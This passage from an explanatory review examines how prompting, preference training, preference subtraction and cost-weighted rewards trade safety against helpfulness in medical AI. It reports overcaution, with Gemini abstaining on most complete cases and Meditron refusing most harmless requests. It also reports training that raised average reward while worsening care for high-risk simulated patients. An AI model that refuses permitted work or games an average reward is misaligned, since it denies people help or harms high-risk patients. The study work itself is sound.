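A guideline also reflects its writers' choice of how to weigh the two errors against each other. A hospital that adopts ALLMTS accepts the weighting implicit in the guideline, whereas one that sets its own threshold, as Yamin and colleagues suggest, can choose its own weighting.

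### Requiring enough evidence

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, from July 2026, tested a simpler procedure, in which a prompt told models to list the evidence they had, list what was missing and decide whether they had enough. If they didn't, they were to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment. The aim was to reduce "unsafe overconfidence", which means giving a definite answer based on too little evidence without clearly admitting uncertainty or asking for what was missing.

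Four models each answered 300 questions with a standard prompt and again with the new one. A fifth model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged the answers. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on cases that contained everything needed for a diagnosis.

| Model | Overconfident answers: standard → new prompt | Fall in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% → 27.0% | 2 points |
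| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% → 15.3% | 7 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% → 5.7% | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% → 50.7% | 58 points |

Across the four models, the share of overconfident answers fell by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by only 13.1 points when Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers. The two judges disagreed about 1,162 of the 3,534 answers that both scored, and GPT-5.4-nano was stricter on all but 15 of those. Two physicians reviewed 46 answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe, and agreed with Sonnet on all of them. In another sample of 120 answers, physicians considered 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%.

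The change in behavior was real, though its size is uncertain. To check whether the judge was simply rewarding headings such as "evidence missing", the study kept the headings but told the models to commit to a definite answer. Overconfidence rose to 79.8%, compared with 22.9% for the full prompt on the same questions.

The prompt probably reduced total error for GPT-5.5, because the number of correct diagnoses barely fell. It may also have helped Claude Opus 4.8, though that depends more on which judge is right. Gemini mostly replaced overconfidence with failure to answer, as its abstention rate on complete cases rose from 18% to 82%. The diagnosis figures come from a single model judge, and no physician checked its scores.

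### Training on judged answers

Developers can also train a medical assistant to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, from December 2025, did this in five rounds with four small open models. It used the prompts that Chen and colleagues had sorted into four levels of harm. Each round worked as follows:

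1. The model answered about 8,200 requests.
2. A judge, which was either the model itself or another model, labeled each answer as acceptance, caution or refusal.
3. A fixed table turned the labels into scores. Only acceptance earned credit for a harmless request, and only refusal did for a severely harmful one. For a mildly harmful request, caution was enough.
4. The first stage of training, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, marked each answer as good or bad and made the good ones more likely.
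5. The second stage, direct preference optimization, needed a good and a bad answer to the same request. The original model wrote the missing one to order, such as a refusal to set against an acceptance. The researchers discarded it if the judge found that it didn't fit the order.
6. The next round began with the version from whichever stage had the better combined score, with 60% of the weight on safety and 40% on not refusing harmless requests.

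As in Chen and colleagues' own test, a model that refuses everything gets a high safety score, here about 0.78. After one round, Meditron-8B's safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81, but the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused or hedged on also rose, from 17% to 79%.

Separating the two kinds of request shows the exchange more clearly. Since about 21.5% of the requests were harmless,

safety score = 0.215 × (1 − wrongful refusal rate) + 0.785 × score on harmful requests.

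Meditron's score on harmful requests rose from about 0.50 to 0.97. If points on harmful and harmless requests count equally, the training round was an improvement only where more than about 57% of requests are harmful, which is true of few health services.

The same calculation gives approximate results for the first and last rounds. GPT-4o-mini judged these answers, whichever model had acted as judge during training:

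| Model (judge during training) | Score on harmful requests: round 1 → 5 | Wrongful refusals: round 1 → 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B (itself) | 0.63 → 0.82 | 19% → 22% |
| Llama-8B (itself) | 0.67 → 0.75 | 19% → 28% |
| Meditron-8B (itself) | 0.94 → 0.92 | 81% → 53% |
| Mistral-7B (itself) | 0.52 → 0.57 | 17% → 18% |
| Mistral-7B (a Llama-3B trained to judge) | 0.60 → 0.84 | 23% → 33% |

Llama-3B came closest to reducing total error, handling harmful requests much better with only a small rise in wrongful refusals. It did better on both measures in round 4 than in round 1. For Llama-8B and the second version of Mistral, one type of error fell as the other rose. Later rounds partly reversed Meditron's overreaction, but it still wrongly refused or hedged on about half of the harmless requests.

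A developer who relies on a poor judge during training can miss over-refusal. Mistral's rate of wrongful refusals was no more than 2% by its own judgments, but 14% to 22% by GPT-4o-mini's. In another run, Meditron wrongly refused 9% of harmless requests in the last round according to the trained Llama-3B judge, but 46% according to GPT-4o-mini.

The study measured how models respond when asked, for example, to help falsify patient records. It didn't test triage or risk prediction, so it can't show whether this training makes clinical judgments more or less cautious.

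### Subtracting a learned preference

If safety training makes certain words more likely whatever the question, a developer could subtract that change instead of retraining the model. Tran and colleagues measured the change on random text, as part of their evidence that safety training causes refusals. They then used it as a correction:

corrected score of a word = score after safety training − average change on random text.

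They applied this to the first 20 tokens of each answer, using a separate average for each position. Suppose safety training raises the score of "Unfortunately" by 3 on random text and by 7 on a request for a weapon. Subtracting 3 removes the general preference for refusing but leaves an increase of 4 on the weapon request.

GPT-4 preferred the safety-trained model's answers to the original model's 67% of the time after the correction, up from 59% before it. Safety remained high, so the correction improved helpfulness without an equal loss of safety and reduced total error on these tests. Quality improved less than refusals fell, because some answers no longer began with an apology but still weren't helpful.

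Li and colleagues used a similar idea to correct models that gave kinder or more harm-averse survey answers than real people. They asked each question twice, once with a description of the person to imitate and once with only "You are a survey respondent". The second answer shows what the model prefers by default. They then divided it out:

corrected probability ∝ probability with the description / (probability without it)^α.

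An α of zero changes nothing, and an α of 1 removes the whole default preference. For Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought the average answers close to real people's in all six categories of bias, while an α of 1 overcorrected in several. The study measured whether answers leaned in the right direction on average, so it doesn't show that the model was right about more individual people.

Neither study tested whether its method improves clinical prediction, and there is reason to expect little from either on a simple risk label. Suppose a model asked about risk without any patient data says "HIGH" 80% of the time (odds of 4). For a particular patient, it says "HIGH" with a probability of 90% (odds of 9). With an α of 0.5, the corrected odds are 9 / √4 = 4.5, or 82%. Because the default odds are the same for every patient, the correction divides everyone's odds by 2. Subtracting a fixed amount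 from the score of "HIGH" would also divide everyone's odds by a constant.

Either correction would therefore act like a new threshold, reducing false alarms but increasing misses and leaving the ranking unchanged. A hospital would also need data from patients with known outcomes to choose α, and it could use the same data to recalibrate the model directly.

### Putting costs into the training score

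Training can also include the costs of errors explicitly, but a scoring formula may imply a cost ratio that nobody chose. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) searches for better triage programs using the score

0.85 × accuracy + 0.15 × share of emergencies caught.

A missed emergency lowers both terms, while a false alarm lowers only the first. If emergencies are a share e of the cases, a missed emergency lowers the total by 1 + 0.15 / (0.85 × e) times as much as a false alarm does. That is about 1.4 times as much when half the cases are emergencies, 2.8 times when a tenth are, and 9.8 times when 2% are. The same formula therefore rewards caution much more when emergencies are rare.

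Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, used costs to train a model to decide when to stop asking questions. Their study used MedGemma-4B and simulated patients. The model could ask about one finding at a time before choosing an action, such as routine evaluation or emergency treatment. Its reward was

value of the action for the patient's true condition − 0.03 × number of questions.

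If the action was worth 0.90 and the model had asked three questions, the reward was 0.81. The model attempted each case eight times, and training reinforced the attempts with higher rewards. Because the simulator's probabilities were known, the researchers could also calculate the best possible sequence of questions.

One task involved patients with chest or abdominal pain. On 60 test cases, the best strategy asked 3.8 questions on average.

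| Training | Average reward | Reward on high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Reward for the outcome only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Extra credit for informative questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Separate training for asking and acting | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

Training on the outcome alone reduced needless questions and raised the average reward, but it made the model worse on high-risk patients. About 60% of the gain in reward equals the penalties for questions the model no longer asked. In one high-risk case, the best strategy was to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, but the trained model most often asked one question and admitted the patient.

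Giving the model extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition worked better. The average reward rose, while the reward on high-risk cases stayed about the same as before training. This looks like a small reduction in total error, although the test set had only two high-risk patients. After separate training to ask and to act, the model asked five questions per patient, more than the best strategy needed. An earlier version did better on high-risk patients, but the researchers had picked it using the test cases.

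The amount of credit also affects how many questions the model asks. In a task about doses of blood thinners, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 on the study's scale. Credit of 0.1 per unit makes such a question worth about 0.033, just above the 0.03 penalty for asking it. At that level, the model asked 2.7 questions on average, close to the best strategy's 3.0. It asked only 1.2 with credit of 0.03, and 4.1 with credit of 0.2. Asking close to the best number of questions still didn't raise the average reward, because extra information was of little benefit in this task.

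Further training can also weaken a model's good behavior. Murphy and Saenz trained a model to make decisions about repeat prescriptions, first on examples of careful questioning and then on the outcome. The second stage raised the average reward from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered the reward on the seven high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. Adding a reward for informative questions didn't prevent the loss, as the high-risk reward was still only 0.043.

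The researchers chose the value of each action, and clinicians haven't validated those values. The simulated patients also answered every question accurately, with each finding either present or absent. A developer using this method for real patients would need to settle the values first, then check results for high-risk patients separately after training, because the average reward can rise while their care gets worse.
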